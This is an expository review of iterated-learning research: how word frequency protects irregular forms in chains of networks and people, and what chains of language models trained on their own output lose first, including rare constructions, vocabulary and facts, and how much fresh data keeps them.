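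The *lufian* class was the largest and the least restricted in form, so any verb could join it. A few *fremman* verbs moved towards the *deman* class instead, apparently the ones that already resembled its members.

The simulation does not measure how much the loss of marks contributed to the erosion of the small classes. Hare and Elman did not run a chain in which those classes kept their marks, and they trained the network that learned the older forms for three times as long as the later ones. The small classes might have eroded under the shorter training even with their marks intact.

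A second experiment in the same paper tested whether the class that absorbs other words has to be large. A network learned to sort made-up words into six classes of 32 words each. Five classes each had a characteristic sound pattern, and the sixth contained everything else. When the network sorted 32 new words of the "everything else" type, it put 28 in the sixth class, although that class made up only a sixth of the training words. It also put words there that resembled none of the training words. A pattern can therefore become the default without being the most common if the other patterns apply only to words with particular sounds.

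### Common verbs and verbs with close relatives

In 1993 Hare and Elman trained networks on 106 strong verbs and 327 weak verbs together, basing the strong verbs' frequencies on Chaucer's works. Each of the ten generations made 15 passes through the training data. To imitate the flow of new weak verbs into English, they doubled the frequency of the weak verbs after the fourth generation and raised it again at the ninth.

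Frequency was a strong protection. Of the 28 strong verbs that the network saw at least twice per pass, only three became regular over nine generations. What happened to the less common strong verbs depended on their class:

| Classes of strong verbs | Uncommon verbs at the start | Still correct in generation 1 | Generation 4 | Generation 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The class of *drink* and *find*, whose members all share a sound pattern | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
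| The next five classes, with some shared sounds | 45 | 27 | 22 | 9 |
| The last six classes, with few or no shared sounds | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The surviving verbs often closely resembled a common verb. *Tear*, which follows the same pattern as the common verb *bear*, outlasted the other uncommon verbs in its class. But the classes whose verbs survived better also tended to be larger, and the first six classes contained 21 of the 27 common verbs in all twelve. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of shared sounds from that of belonging to a large class with common members.

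Resemblance also made some weak verbs strong. Over the first five generations, 11 weak verbs dropped their suffix. Each joined one of the five best-protected classes, and six joined the class of *drink*. Verbs joined classes whose members they already sounded like, as *wear* did when it acquired *wore*. Most changes were still towards the regular pattern, since 44 of the 74 uncommon strong verbs had lost their correct forms by the fourth generation.

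Hare and Elman's 1995 article traces all these results to the speed of learning. A network learns a pattern faster and with fewer errors if the pattern is very frequent or shares its sounds with many others. Training stopped before the errors had levelled off, so the errors each network passed on were in the hardest patterns.

Common forms of a word can also help its rare irregular forms survive. Wu, Cotterell and O'Donnell found, in *Morphological Irregularity Correlates with Frequency* (2019), that irregularity correlates with frequency both for individual forms and for whole words with all their inflections. The strength of the correlation differs between the two levels, apparently because a common word often has a few rare forms, which can "free-ride" on the common ones. This fits the conjecture of Cotterell and colleagues that a rare irregular form can survive if it resembles a frequent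 one. Predicting which forms a chain will lose therefore requires the frequencies of related forms as well as each form's own.

### Why a bottleneck spares common exceptions

In those simulations, frequency helped because the network practised common verbs more. Frequency also helps when learners have perfect memories but hear only part of the language. Kirby (2001), in *Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure*, simulated a chain that began with an unstructured language. The language became structured without natural selection or any reward for successful communication. According to Sevestre and Dupoux's (2025) summary in *Frequency & Compositionality in Emergent Communication*, the model had 25 meanings. When some were much more common than others, the common ones developed shorter, irregular expressions.

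A simplified calculation shows why such exceptions can last. Suppose 25 meanings all begin with irregular names. The second most common meaning occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Each learner hears 50 examples, remembers every name it hears and applies a general rule to the other meanings.

| Meaning | Share of examples | Chance that a learner misses it | Irregular name survives 10 handovers | Survives 50 handovers |
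|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 26% | under 0.001% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3rd | 8.7% | 1% | 90% | 59% |
| 5th | 5.2% | 7% | 50% | 3% |
| 10th | 2.6% | 27% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| Any meaning, if all are equally common | 4% | 13% | 25% | 0.1% |

After ten handovers, about five irregular names remain on average when some meanings are more common than others, compared with about six when all are equally common. After 50 handovers, about three remain under unequal frequencies and practically none under equal ones. A short experiment that only counts surviving exceptions could therefore miss the effect of frequency, though it would be visible in which exceptions survive.

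Sevestre and Dupoux looked for the same pattern in neural networks, using about a million objects. A speaker network described an object with a string of symbols, and a listener network tried to reconstruct the object from the string. The researchers measured regularity by checking whether similar objects received similar messages, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When some objects appeared more often than others, messages for common objects scored about 0.28 and those for rare objects about 0.38. When all objects appeared equally often, both groups scored 0.28 to 0.29.

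The messages for common objects were thus no less regular than in the control condition, and the gap arose because the messages for rare objects became more regular. When the researchers made the frequencies even more unequal, the rare objects' score rose to about 0.45, while the listener's accuracy on them fell from about 98 to 94 percent. This was not a full chain, because the speaker kept learning throughout and only the listener started afresh. But the result fits the idea that rarity puts items under pressure to follow a rule, and that frequency only exempts common items from that pressure.

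### A preference that ignores frequency

Frequency can also matter when the learner's preference is the same for every item. *Frequency-Dependent Regularization in Iterated Learning* (Morgan and Levy, 2016) examines word order in phrases such as *bread and butter*. In printed books, *bread and butter* outnumbers *butter and bread* by 99 to 1, while *radio and television* outnumbers its reverse by only 63 to 37. General tendencies, such as putting the shorter word first, explain part of these preferences. Across 594 phrases, the more common ones kept more consistently to one order, sometimes against the general tendency. For example, *ladies and gentlemen* puts the female word first, although English phrases usually start with the male word.

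Morgan and Levy use "regularisation" to mean reduced variation, so a phrase can become more regular by appearing more consistently in one order, even if that order is an exception to the general rule.

They first tried a standard chain of Bayesian learners. How often each generation heard a phrase made no difference to how fixed its order eventually became. They then added one step. After estimating the share θ of one order, the learner exaggerates it slightly before speaking:

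f(θ) = ∫₀^θ [t(1 − t)]^(R − 1) dt / ∫₀^1 [t(1 − t)]^(R − 1) dt

When R is 1, the share stays the same, and when R is above 1, the order with the larger share gains a little. The function contains no term for how common the phrase is.

Take a phrase for which the general tendencies favour one order by 60 to 40, with R = 1.1. With the moderately strong prior that Morgan and Levy use in one set of simulations, a learner who hears that order x times in N estimates its share as (x + 5)/(N + 8), as if it had already heard the order five times and its reverse three times. Suppose 70 percent of the examples have the favoured order:

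| Examples per generation | Learner's estimate | Share after exaggeration | Long-run share, leaving out chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.7% | 67.6% | 64% |
| 100 | 69.4% | 70.5% | 81% |
| 500 | 69.9% | 71.0% | 98% |

The exaggeration adds about one percentage point in every row. With ten examples, the prior subtracts more than three points, so the share falls. With 500 examples, the prior subtracts only a tenth of a point, and the small gains accumulate. Without the exaggeration, the long-run share would be 62.5 percent in all three rows.

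Chance can also lead a common phrase to settle on the unexpected order. With 500 examples, if the favoured order's share falls below about 45 percent, by the same calculation it then drops to about 4 percent. In Morgan and Levy's simulations, which include chance, some chains also settled on the unexpected order when the phrase was common enough. After Morgan and Levy tuned R and the strength of the prior, the model also reproduced the overall shape of the preferences in the 594 real phrases.

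This means that in chains of networks, a bias in producing language can have different effects from a bias in learning it, because more data outweighs only the learning bias. Sampling at a temperature below 1 biases production towards the most probable variant of both common and rare phrases. A chain that samples this way might therefore make its most common phrases the most rigid, although Morgan and Levy did not test language models.

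### Plurals in chains of people

Smith, Ashton and Sims-Williams (2023), in *The Relationship Between Frequency and Irregularity in the Evolution of Linguistic Structure*, tested the effect of frequency on human learners. They ran 40 chains of five generations, with two people in each generation (400 in total). Each pair learned invented singular and plural names for six objects, then used them in a guessing game. One partner's names became the next pair's training data.

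At the start, every plural was an exception. Three objects had a plural unrelated to the singular, a pattern that linguists call suppletion, as in *go* and *went*. The other three each had their own suffix. In half of the chains, participants saw every object 16 times during training. In the other half, they saw two objects 24 times each and the other four 12 times each. One of the two common objects had a suppletive plural and the other had a suffix.

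The researchers measured regularity by counting how many objects formed their plural in the same way, from one to six. This number rose over the generations, but more slowly for common objects that began with suppletive plurals (p = 0.003). Suppletive plurals resisted change somewhat at any frequency, and in a further test, high frequency strengthened this resistance (p = 0.044).

Common objects with suffixes had no such protection, probably because their suffixes tended to spread to other words. Eighteen of the chains with unequal frequencies developed a clear majority plural, and in 12 of them the majority suffix had first appeared on a common object. About six would be expected if each of the three original suffixes had been equally likely to become the majority form. High frequency can therefore preserve an exception that applies to only one word, but it can also help an exception that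 can spread become the new rule.

The participants' errors suggest that learning is the cause. Participants reproduced suppletive plurals and one-off suffixes less accurately than widely shared suffixes, but this gap was smaller for frequent words. The names, including common ones, grew longer over the generations, which counts against the alternative explanation that people make common words irregular by shortening them.

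The effect was small, which is unsurprising because the common objects appeared only twice as often as the rare ones. Five generations are also too few to tell whether frequency preserves an exception or only delays its loss. The experiment began with exceptions already in place, so it could not show how exceptions arise in a language.

### Exceptions that spread from speaker to speaker

*Went* was originally the past tense of *wend*. In the fifteenth century it began to replace *yed*, the past tense of *go*, which was already irregular. The change didn't require any learner to make a mistake, because English speakers already used both verbs for going.

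Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Agent-based models for the evolution of morphological alternation patterns*, simulate this kind of change. Their standard simulation has 20 speakers in a social network. Each speaker has 1,000 words, and each word has six forms. The speakers' dialects differ in some stems. In each of 2,000 rounds, every speaker sends 100 forms to its neighbours, and a listener who hears an unfamiliar form adopts it 5 percent of the time. Speakers also occasionally replace unusual patterns of stems with more common ones. No speaker is born or dies, so none has to learn the language from scratch.

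Words with two or more unrelated stems emerged because speakers adopted a neighbour's stem for some forms of a word and kept their own for others. Frequent use protects old exceptions in a chain, but in this population it also gives new ones more opportunities to spread.

These simulations are better evidence that exceptions can spread this way than that they usually do. The researchers supplied the competing stems at the start. They used pairs of large language models to rate the plausibility of the resulting languages from 1 to 4. The standard simulation averaged 2.62, and a frequent criticism was that too many words had unrelated stems. In an existing database of 34 languages, 90 percent of the recorded combinations of language and word type have at most three such words. Simulations with lower adoption rates tended to receive higher ratings, but scores varied widely between runs.

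A population can also maintain an exception that individual learners keep getting wrong. *The regularity game* (Cuskley, Castellano and colleagues, 2017) simulates 1,000 speakers who each use a regular form, an irregular form or both for a verb, and change their usage after talking to one another. If speakers have no preference for regular forms, the form that most of them start with usually wins, however common the verb is. The simulation then replaces speakers at a steady rate with "children" who use the regular form until they hear the irregular one. Verbs that make up less than about 16 percent of conversations become entirely regular, while more common ones remain mostly irregular indefinitely.

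The 16 percent figure depends on how quickly children replace adults. With the simulation's settings, a speaker stays for about 100 rounds and listens about once per round, so the threshold means hearing the verb roughly 16 times in a lifetime. Every verb, however frequent, became regular if fewer than about 38 percent of speakers used the irregular form at the start. A related analysis, *General three-state model with biased population replacement* (2014), found that the sudden threshold appears only if individual speakers can use both forms. If each speaker uses only one form, either every verb becomes regular or regularization varies gradually with frequency.

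A chain with one teacher per generation has no counterpart to these conversations. If that teacher loses an exception, the next learner cannot hear it from anyone else, whereas a child in a population can learn it from other speakers. A single chain can still keep some exceptions. In *Acquisition and Evolution of Natural Language*, learners who chose the simplest grammar that fitted their data passed on stable exceptions for 1,000 generations. But a single chain cannot show a form spreading from one group of speakers to another.

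A fixed list of verbs also leaves out new words. *Internal and external dynamics in language* (2014), a study of a historical corpus of English, found that about as many verbs became irregular as became regular. *Quit* and *lit*, for example, replaced *quitted* and *lighted*. The total number of irregular verbs changed little between 1830 and 1990, according to Cuskley and colleagues' summary of the study, and the regular share grew mainly because new verbs took *-ed*. The proportion of irregular verbs can therefore fall even if no verb loses its irregular form.

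## What chains of language models lose first

A chain of language models can lose words, sentence structures and facts at the same time. Shumailov and colleagues reported the first results in a 2023 preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*, and then in their 2024 article. They found that later models were worse at predicting human text, but they did not measure which parts of the language had been lost. Researchers have since counted particular constructions, verb forms, words and facts.

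### The OPT-125m experiment

Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m on Wikipedia articles from wikitext-2, cut into blocks of 64 tokens. The model then generated the next 64 tokens after each block, and these continuations became the next training set. Every later generation started from the best model trained on the real articles, so its weights already held some information from them. They ran each condition five times.

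Training on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. In the chain that kept no original data, later models lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points, but the second reading fits better with a starting value of 34. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, performance fell only slightly. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026), which took its data from the published graphs, describes a sharp rise in perplexity within one generation, followed by a plateau.

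Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three sources of error: limited samples, limited models and imperfect learning. All three could have contributed, and the experiment does not separate them. Random sampling probably played a small part, because the models generated text with beam search. This method keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step, so it discards most unlikely words before they can reach the next model.

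Later generations produced more passages that were highly probable under the first model, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced. For example, given a prompt about medieval church towers, the fifth generation listed languages and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Counting all improbable text as surviving rare material would therefore include new errors. Penalising repeated phrases made the later models even worse, so repetition was not the only problem.

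The article reports no parallel line of models that kept training on real text, but *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) includes one. By the fifth generation, the chain's perplexity on human text was 2.13 times that of the parallel line for Pythia-160M and 1.46 times for the larger Gemma-2-2B, so repeated training alone does not explain the damage.

### Which constructions disappear

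Guo and colleagues tested whether chains of LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B models lose some things before others. These models have more than fifty times as many parameters as OPT-125m. The researchers started with 50,000 passages of 100 to 300 tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 continuations, and the researchers trained a new copy of the base model on them.

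Guo and colleagues sorted 50 sentence constructions into four groups by frequency. In the LLaMA-2 chain, the rarest quarter kept 32 percent of its original entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88 percent. The program that identified constructions made more mistakes with rare ones, but they calculate that correcting for this would raise the rarest quarter's figure only to about 39 percent.

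These percentages measure entropy, not the share of uses that survive. A construction with share p adds −p log₂ p to the total entropy. If a rare construction falls from 1 percent of sentences to 0.42 percent, it loses 58 percent of its uses but only half of its entropy. A very common construction can even lose entropy by spreading, since one that grows from 40 to 60 percent of sentences goes from 0.53 bits to 0.44. The 88 percent figure therefore does not show that the common constructions became rarer.

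Guo and colleagues also recorded the last generation in which each construction still had more than half of its original entropy:

| Kind of construction | Examples | Average last generation |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | *The dog chased the cat*; *the dog is old* | 8.7 |
| Morphological | Passives and comparatives | 6.1 |
| Pragmatic | *It was Mary who called*; *that dog, I like it* | 4.2 |
| Discourse | Rhetorical questions; *"Stop," said Mary* | 3.1 |

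The constructions that disappeared first were the ones that depend most on context. *It was Mary who called* makes sense only if someone wants to know who called, whereas *Mary called* fits almost anywhere. Guo and colleagues suggest that language models handle grammatical form better than a speaker's purpose. But they also found a correlation of 0.73 between how long a construction lasted and the logarithm of its type frequency. Context-dependent constructions tend to be rare, so either property could explain the order of loss. Comparing equally common constructions that differ in how much they depend on context would help to separate the two explanations.

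Constructions of each kind also varied in how long they lasted. The morphological ones lasted until generation 6.1 on average, but the passive lasted until generation 9 and the comparative until generation 8, so others in that group must have disappeared much earlier.

### Frequency or grammatical depth?

Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, proposes that constructions disappear because they require several nested grammatical relations. On Liu's scale, a word such as *however* has a depth of 0, a passive 2 and a subjunctive 3. Liu ran chains of five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each generation started from its teacher's weights and trained on 3,000 texts the teacher had generated.

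Across 17 features of the text, the rate of decline correlated more strongly with a feature's depth (0.54) than with its frequency (0.23). In GPT-2, connecting words such as *however* and *moreover* more than doubled, while passives fell by 56 percent and question marks by 92 percent. When Liu trained models on human text instead, the correlation with depth almost vanished.

Other results make depth look less like a general law. In Pythia-1.4B, question marks became 44 percent more common, and seven of the 17 features did not reliably change in one direction across the five models. The depth scale also involves some judgement. Liu gives irregular past tenses a depth of 2 because they often appeared in embedded clauses in a sample, although *she ran* is grammatically no more complex than *she walked*. The overall correlation remained significant when Liu gave irregular past tenses a depth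 of 1 instead.

Sampling drift alone does not explain the changes in Liu's chains. GPT-2 produced about one exclamation mark per thousand tokens, or roughly 800 in each generation's text. Sampling drift would typically change that number by about 90 over ten handovers, but exclamation marks fell by 99 percent. Either the models learned to avoid them or the way Liu chose the output suppressed them. Liu used a temperature of 0.9, allowed only the 50 most likely tokens and penalised repetition, though the link with depth also appeared with other ways of choosing output.

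The passive declined at fairly similar rates in the two studies. Its entropy fell below half its original level after generation 9 in Guo and colleagues' chain, and its frequency did so by generation 10 in Liu's GPT-2 chain.

### Irregular verbs

English irregular forms declined in Guo and colleagues' LLaMA-2 chain, by 11.2 percent after three generations, 21.6 percent after five and 42.7 percent after ten. *Wringed* had replaced *wrung* by the third generation, while *went* lasted until the tenth, when *goed* appeared in sentences such as "He goed to the store and bought groceries."

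Guo and colleagues report that 94 percent of regularised forms appeared in grammatically suitable contexts, which suggests that the models were using *wringed* and *goed* as real past tenses. Although this figure appears next to the example of *went*, it does not measure how often *went* survived, and the article gives no such rate.

The size of the overall decline is also unclear. The share of regular forms rose from 62 to 87 percent. If all the other forms were irregular, their share fell from 38 to 13 percent, a drop of two thirds, not 42.7 percent. The two figures must measure different things, but Guo and colleagues do not explain how they are related. Both still indicate regularisation, as do the results for Mistral, where the regular share rose to 84 percent.

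Liu's results are less consistent. In GPT-2, irregular past tenses became 52 percent less common and regular ones 80 percent more common, but in Pythia-1.4B the irregular ones became 18 percent more common. Liu counted verbs in free text, so a model could use fewer irregular past tenses without getting any wrong, for example by choosing *walked* over *ran* more often. Guo and colleagues' controlled list of verbs is the better test of whether a model has replaced an exception with a regular form.

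### Why sentence structure became more consistent before it degraded

Some damage came after an apparent improvement. Guo and colleagues scored how closely differences in meaning matched differences in sentence structure. Pairs such as *Anna sent a parcel to Tom* and *the nurse handed a cup to the patient* raise the score because they have similar meanings and the same structure. In the LLaMA-2 chain, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation 3 and then fell to 0.31 by generation 10.

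The same pressure towards simplicity could cause both changes. Suppose a language has two ways to describe giving, *gave John a book* and *gave a book to John*. Losing one makes structure easier to predict from meaning, so the score rises. If later models in the chain use one vague sentence pattern for giving, lending and promising, different meanings share a structure and the score falls.

Such a score can also rise if the text expresses fewer meanings, so Guo and colleagues estimated how many independent dimensions the meanings varied along. This number barely changed, from 12.4 to 12.1, while the score rose, and then dropped to 7.2. In a separate test, the models translated new sentences into logical formulas, and their accuracy followed a similar course, rising from 34 to 39 percent and then falling to 21.

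Another possible cause of the early rise is the removal of noise from human text. To check this, Guo and colleagues started a second chain from 50,000 artificial passages with regular verbs and consistent sentence patterns. The score began at 0.52, reached 0.54 in generation 3 and fell to 0.33 by generation 10. They conclude that removing noise cannot explain the rise.

The control supports that conclusion only weakly, because the rise was 0.02, a third of the rise in the main chain. At generation 10, the main chain's five seeds scored from 0.29 to 0.33, so a difference of 0.02 is well within the variation between runs, though the later fall is much clearer.

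The strongest evidence for the iterated-learning account is that selecting passages by how well they worked in language tasks prevented most of the fall that followed the initial rise, while discarding passages at random did not. Guo and colleagues also argue that a rise followed by a fall points to iterated learning, because ordinary model collapse predicts only decline. But Mobahi and colleagues' theory of self-distillation also allows a few rounds of copying to help before further rounds do harm.

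### Where the prompts came from

Guo and colleagues do not say whether their 50-token prompts came from human text. If the prompts did, a fully closed chain, with no human text even in the prompts, might lose rare constructions faster than theirs.

The answer matters even more for the control with regular data. Human prompts would have brought irregular verbs and varied sentence patterns into a chain that was supposed to start without them, so the models might have had noise to remove. Repeating the control with prompts from the artificial passages, or with no prompts, would settle this.

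Both chains also restarted from the same pretrained weights, which could explain why they ended with nearly the same score, whatever text they started from.

### How much the match with human data proves

Guo and colleagues compare how frequency affects regularisation in their models with the human pattern that Morgan and Levy described. The line for the models has a slope of −8.0 and the line for people has a slope of −7.2. These slopes are better evidence of similarity than the R-squared of 0.94 that the abstract gives for the match. R-squared measures how much of the variation in a set of points a fitted curve accounts for, with 1 meaning all of it. According to the graph's caption, the 0.94 belongs to the line fitted to the language models' results, so it measures how closely those results follow a straight line rather than how closely they match the human pattern.

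The similar slopes may have different causes. The human data concern the order of words in phrases such as *bread and butter*, and the language-model experiment had no parallel version with people. Sampling drift alone can also produce a nearly straight line against the logarithm of frequency, even if the learner has no preferences. Under drift alone, words that start with 1, 5, 10 and 20 copies have chances of about 16, 58, 82 and 97 percent of surviving ten handovers. A straight line fitted to these chances against the logarithm of the number of copies has an R-squared above 0.99.

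A stronger test would give people and models the same forms at the same frequencies, then vary how much data each learner sees. An explanation based on a shared preference and a bottleneck would have to predict how the slopes for both groups change.

### Does a flatter word curve mean a narrower language?

If a researcher ranks words from most to least common, their frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law:

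frequency ∝ 1 / rank^α

With an exponent α of 1, the tenth most common word occurs a tenth as often as the most common. With an exponent of 0.82, it occurs about 15 percent as often. A lower exponent therefore means a flatter curve and more even use of words.

In Guo and colleagues' LLaMA-2 chain, the Zipf exponent fell from 1.07 to 0.82 while the vocabulary halved, from 28,412 distinct words to 14,209. The smaller vocabulary is clear evidence of narrowing, but the lower exponent, which Guo and colleagues interpret as narrowing, suggests the opposite. If word frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly with these exponents and vocabulary sizes, the most common word's share of the text would fall from about 13 to 4 percent, and the entropy of word use would rise from about 9.4 to 11.7 bits.

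Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, measured the richness and evenness of GPT-2's word use separately. Each generation inherited the previous weights and trained on text sampled at a set temperature. After nine generations at a temperature of 1, samples of 13,000 words contained 24 percent fewer different words, but the chance that two randomly chosen words were the same had fallen by almost half. Word use had become more even because common words were less dominant. In longer samples, the share of *the* fell from 4.9 to 1.8 percent. The model also became worse at predicting a held-out novel, with perplexity 3.8 times as high as at the start.

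Vocabulary can therefore shrink while the remaining words become more evenly used. But this does not fully explain Guo and colleagues' result, because they used a temperature of 0.8, and Srivastava's chains lost both vocabulary and evenness at 0.7 and 0.9. Temperature also had opposite effects in the two studies. Guo and colleagues found the flattest curve at their lowest temperature, whereas Srivastava found more even word use at higher temperatures. Differences in the models or in how the researchers fitted the curve may explain these conflicting results.

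A single exponent can also hide changes in different parts of the vocabulary. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) compared human texts with versions written by language models, without running a chain. The models' curve was flatter among common words in eight of nine datasets and steeper among rare words in all nine. Reporting the number of different words in samples of equal length, and a separate measure of evenness, would avoid this problem. The samples also have to be long enough, because in texts of up to 1,000 words Srivastava's ninth generation used more different words than the first model.

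In the same chain at a temperature of 1, the most common three-word sequences became more dominant, while common single words became less dominant.

### Less-used languages

Most of these experiments used English. Vanmassenhove (2025) argues in *Losing our Tail, Again* that languages with little text online, or with many word forms, are likely to suffer more. For example, in earlier research on machine translation, systems translating *president* into French preferred the masculine *président* to the feminine *présidente*. The feminine plural *présidentes*, which may be rare but which the grammar sometimes requires, disappeared from their output altogether.

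A word with many forms could lose some of them because each form is rarer than the word as a whole. Suppose a word is expected to appear 12 times in the next training text. If it has only one form, the chance that the form is missing is less than one in 100,000. If the 12 expected occurrences are spread evenly over six forms, each form has a 14 percent chance of being missing, and there is a 58 percent chance that at least one is. A model that has learned the rule can rebuild a missing regular form, so the forms most at risk are irregular ones and those in languages where the model has seen too little text to learn the rules.

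Vanmassenhove argues for this position but does not base it on a chain experiment, and the available measurements don't settle the question. In Srivastava's chains at a temperature of 1, the number of different words fell by 29 percent in English, 32 percent in German, 35 percent in Hindi and 10 percent in Spanish. The loss was slightly larger in German and Hindi than in English, but much smaller in Spanish, even though Spanish has far more verb forms than English. The models and training texts also differed between languages.

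A chain can lose much more than rare forms. In one Chinese model at a temperature of 1.1, the share of Chinese characters in the output fell from 85 percent to 2.2 percent over nine generations, as the text shifted largely to Latin letters. Guo and colleagues found growing regularity in both German and Turkish, but they tested different kinds of verb patterns in each language, so the figures cannot be used to rank the languages by damage.

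### When inherited weights help and when they hurt

Le compared restarting with inheriting on 20,700 abstracts of language processing papers. The papers date from January 2023 to October 2026, after OPT-125m's pretraining. Each generation trained on 30 percent fresh data and 70 percent model output, and Le ran ten generations with four seeds.

Inheriting made the loss of rare words worse. Their average log-probability was 0.83 lower in the inheriting chain than in the parallel line that learned only from fresh data, and 0.48 lower in the restarting chain. The inheriting chain therefore typically gave a rare word about 44 percent of the probability that the parallel line gave it. The gap was still growing by 0.07 per generation in the inheriting chain but had levelled off in the restarting chain.

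Although the abstracts were new, many of their rare words were probably in OPT-125m's pretraining data. Le's explanation is that restarting brings this knowledge back in every generation, while continued training gradually overwrites it.

Le found the opposite result with invented facts. Each of Le's 2,000 fictional people lived in one of 50 cities. The 200 best-known people appeared hundreds of times in each training set, the next 800 a few times and the other 1,000 about once. Le then gave the models openings such as "X lives in" and checked which city they assigned the highest probability.

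When nobody moved, chains with 30 percent fresh data gave the right city for 19 percent of the people if each model restarted and 65 percent if each model inherited. A restarting model could learn about these people only from its latest training set, while an inheriting model could add new facts to those it had already learned.

The inheriting chain beat the parallel line trained entirely on fresh data, which got 55 percent right. But Le apparently restarted the parallel line in every generation, so it could not accumulate facts. The result therefore does not mean that model-written text was better than fresh text. A fair comparison would use an inheriting line trained only on fresh data.

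Restarting therefore preserves knowledge from pretraining better, while inheriting is better for knowledge that enters the chain later. A chain that has to preserve both kinds may do well on a test of one and badly on a test of the other.

### Why a changing world needs a third score

Le also let people move to a different city between generations. The table gives average results for generations 6 to 10, and the first two chains had 30 percent fresh data. An answer is outdated if it names a city where the person used to live.

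| Chance of moving per generation | Restarting: correct | Restarting: outdated | Inheriting: correct | Inheriting: outdated | Only fresh data: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% | 55% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% | 53% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% | 53% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% | 52% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% | 53% |

The inheriting chain was more accurate than the restarting chain at every rate of change, but it gave outdated answers more often. At the highest rate, it named a former home for 21 percent of the people.

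Some outdated answers must be guesses that happen to match a former home. At a 40 percent moving rate, a person has had about three former homes by the later generations, so a random guess from 50 cities would match one of them about 6 percent of the time. Guessing could explain most of the restarting chain's 8 percent, but only a small part of the inheriting chain's 21 percent.

Scoring a model against the original data or against its teacher cannot detect outdated answers. Suppose a woman lives in Paris when the original data are collected and then moves to Lima. If the next model still answers "Paris" because its teacher did, the answer counts as correct on both scores, although it is now false. If the model instead learns from fresh data that she lives in Lima, its correct answer counts as an error on both.

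A researcher therefore also needs a score against the current truth. If gₜ(x) is the true answer to question x at generation t, and fₜ(x) is the model's answer, then

C(t) = (number of questions with fₜ(x) = gₜ(x)) / N

The share of outdated answers has to be recorded separately, because a former home and a random city count as the same kind of error in C(t).

Le describes the expected share of correct facts, q, with the equation

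q(next) = φ + (1 − φ) · σ · (1 − u) · q

where φ is the chance that fresh data supply a fact, σ is the chance that copying preserves it and u is the chance that it changes. Even perfect copying cannot keep every answer current. If φ is 0.3, σ is 1 and u is 0.1, the chain settles at 81 percent correct answers, and the other 19 percent are outdated.

To test the equation, Le estimated φ and σ from restarting chains in which nobody moved, then used them to predict the results of chains in which people did. For people who appeared a few times per training set, the average error was 2.3 percentage points for correct answers and 1.5 for outdated ones. The equation worked poorly for inheriting chains, because new data can directly overwrite old facts in the models' weights. Le also could not calibrate it for the best-known people, whose facts the chains hardly lost when nobody moved.

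New vocabulary did not have the same effect as changing facts. When Le replaced the research abstracts with newer ones in every generation, the restarting chain's gap for rare words grew by only 0.04. A new technical term gives the model more to learn but, unlike a new address, rarely makes an older sentence false. The more faithfully a chain copies an outdated address, the longer the error lasts.

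## How much original data keeps rare patterns alive

Fresh data add some rare items to the next training set, and later generations can then copy those items again. A chain of models therefore holds more rare items than its latest batch of fresh data contains. The size of this surplus depends on how reliably each generation copies.

### The steady state

The equation that Le uses for facts also applies to words. When nothing in the world changes, it needs only two numbers: a, the chance that the fresh data supply an item, and s, the chance that copying transmits an item the previous generation had. If a share q of the items is present now, the share in the next generation is

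q(next) = a + (1 − a) · s · q

In a steady state the share is the same before and after a handover. Writing q* for that share and collecting terms gives q* · [1 − (1 − a)s] = a, so

q* = a / [1 − (1 − a)s]

If fresh data supply 20 percent of the items and copying succeeds 80 percent of the time, the chain settles at 56 percent. Without fresh data, a chain with imperfect copying eventually loses everything. Each handover multiplies the distance to the steady state by (1 − a)s, where a is the share of fresh data and s is the copying success rate. Here the factor is 0.64, so about a tenth of the distance remains after five handovers.

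Le measured a and q* in the trigram chains trained on Darwin. Coverage is relative to the first generation's text. The last column comes from rearranging the formula to s = (1 − a/q*)/(1 − a).

| Fresh share of each text | Coverage of the fresh part alone (a) | Coverage of the whole text, generation 12 (q*) | Growth in perplexity on human text | Implied s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.20 | 7.7 times | – |
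| 10% | 0.15 | 0.49 | 2.8 times | 0.82 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.6 times | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1.3 times | 0.76 |

The first 10 percent of fresh text adds 29 points of coverage, the next 20 percent adds 26, and the 20 percent after that adds only 11, so high coverage requires a lot of fresh text. With s at 0.76, a chain can keep 90 percent of its rare words only if the fresh data alone supply 68 percent of them. For Darwin, this means more than half of every text has to be fresh.

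### Why copying is not equally reliable in every mixture

Le points out that a word is easier or harder to lose depending on how many copies the text holds, and that fresh data change this number. The effect is clearest for a single word. Suppose a word should occur m times per text, and a fraction f of each text is fresh. Under Wright–Fisher drift with fresh data, the chance that the word is present in the long run is

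1 − e^(−f·m·U)

Here U is the average number of generations for which one fresh copy still has descendants, counting its own. It is the sum u₀ + u₁ + u₂ + …, where u₀ = 1 and each later term is 1 − e^(−(1−f)·u), with u the term before it. For a word that should occur once per text, the results are:

| Fresh share | U | Present in the fresh part | Present in the whole text | Average copies when present | Implied s |
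|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 | 10% | 33% | 3.0 | 0.79 |
| 30% | 2.4 | 26% | 51% | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 39% | 58% | 1.7 | 0.53 |

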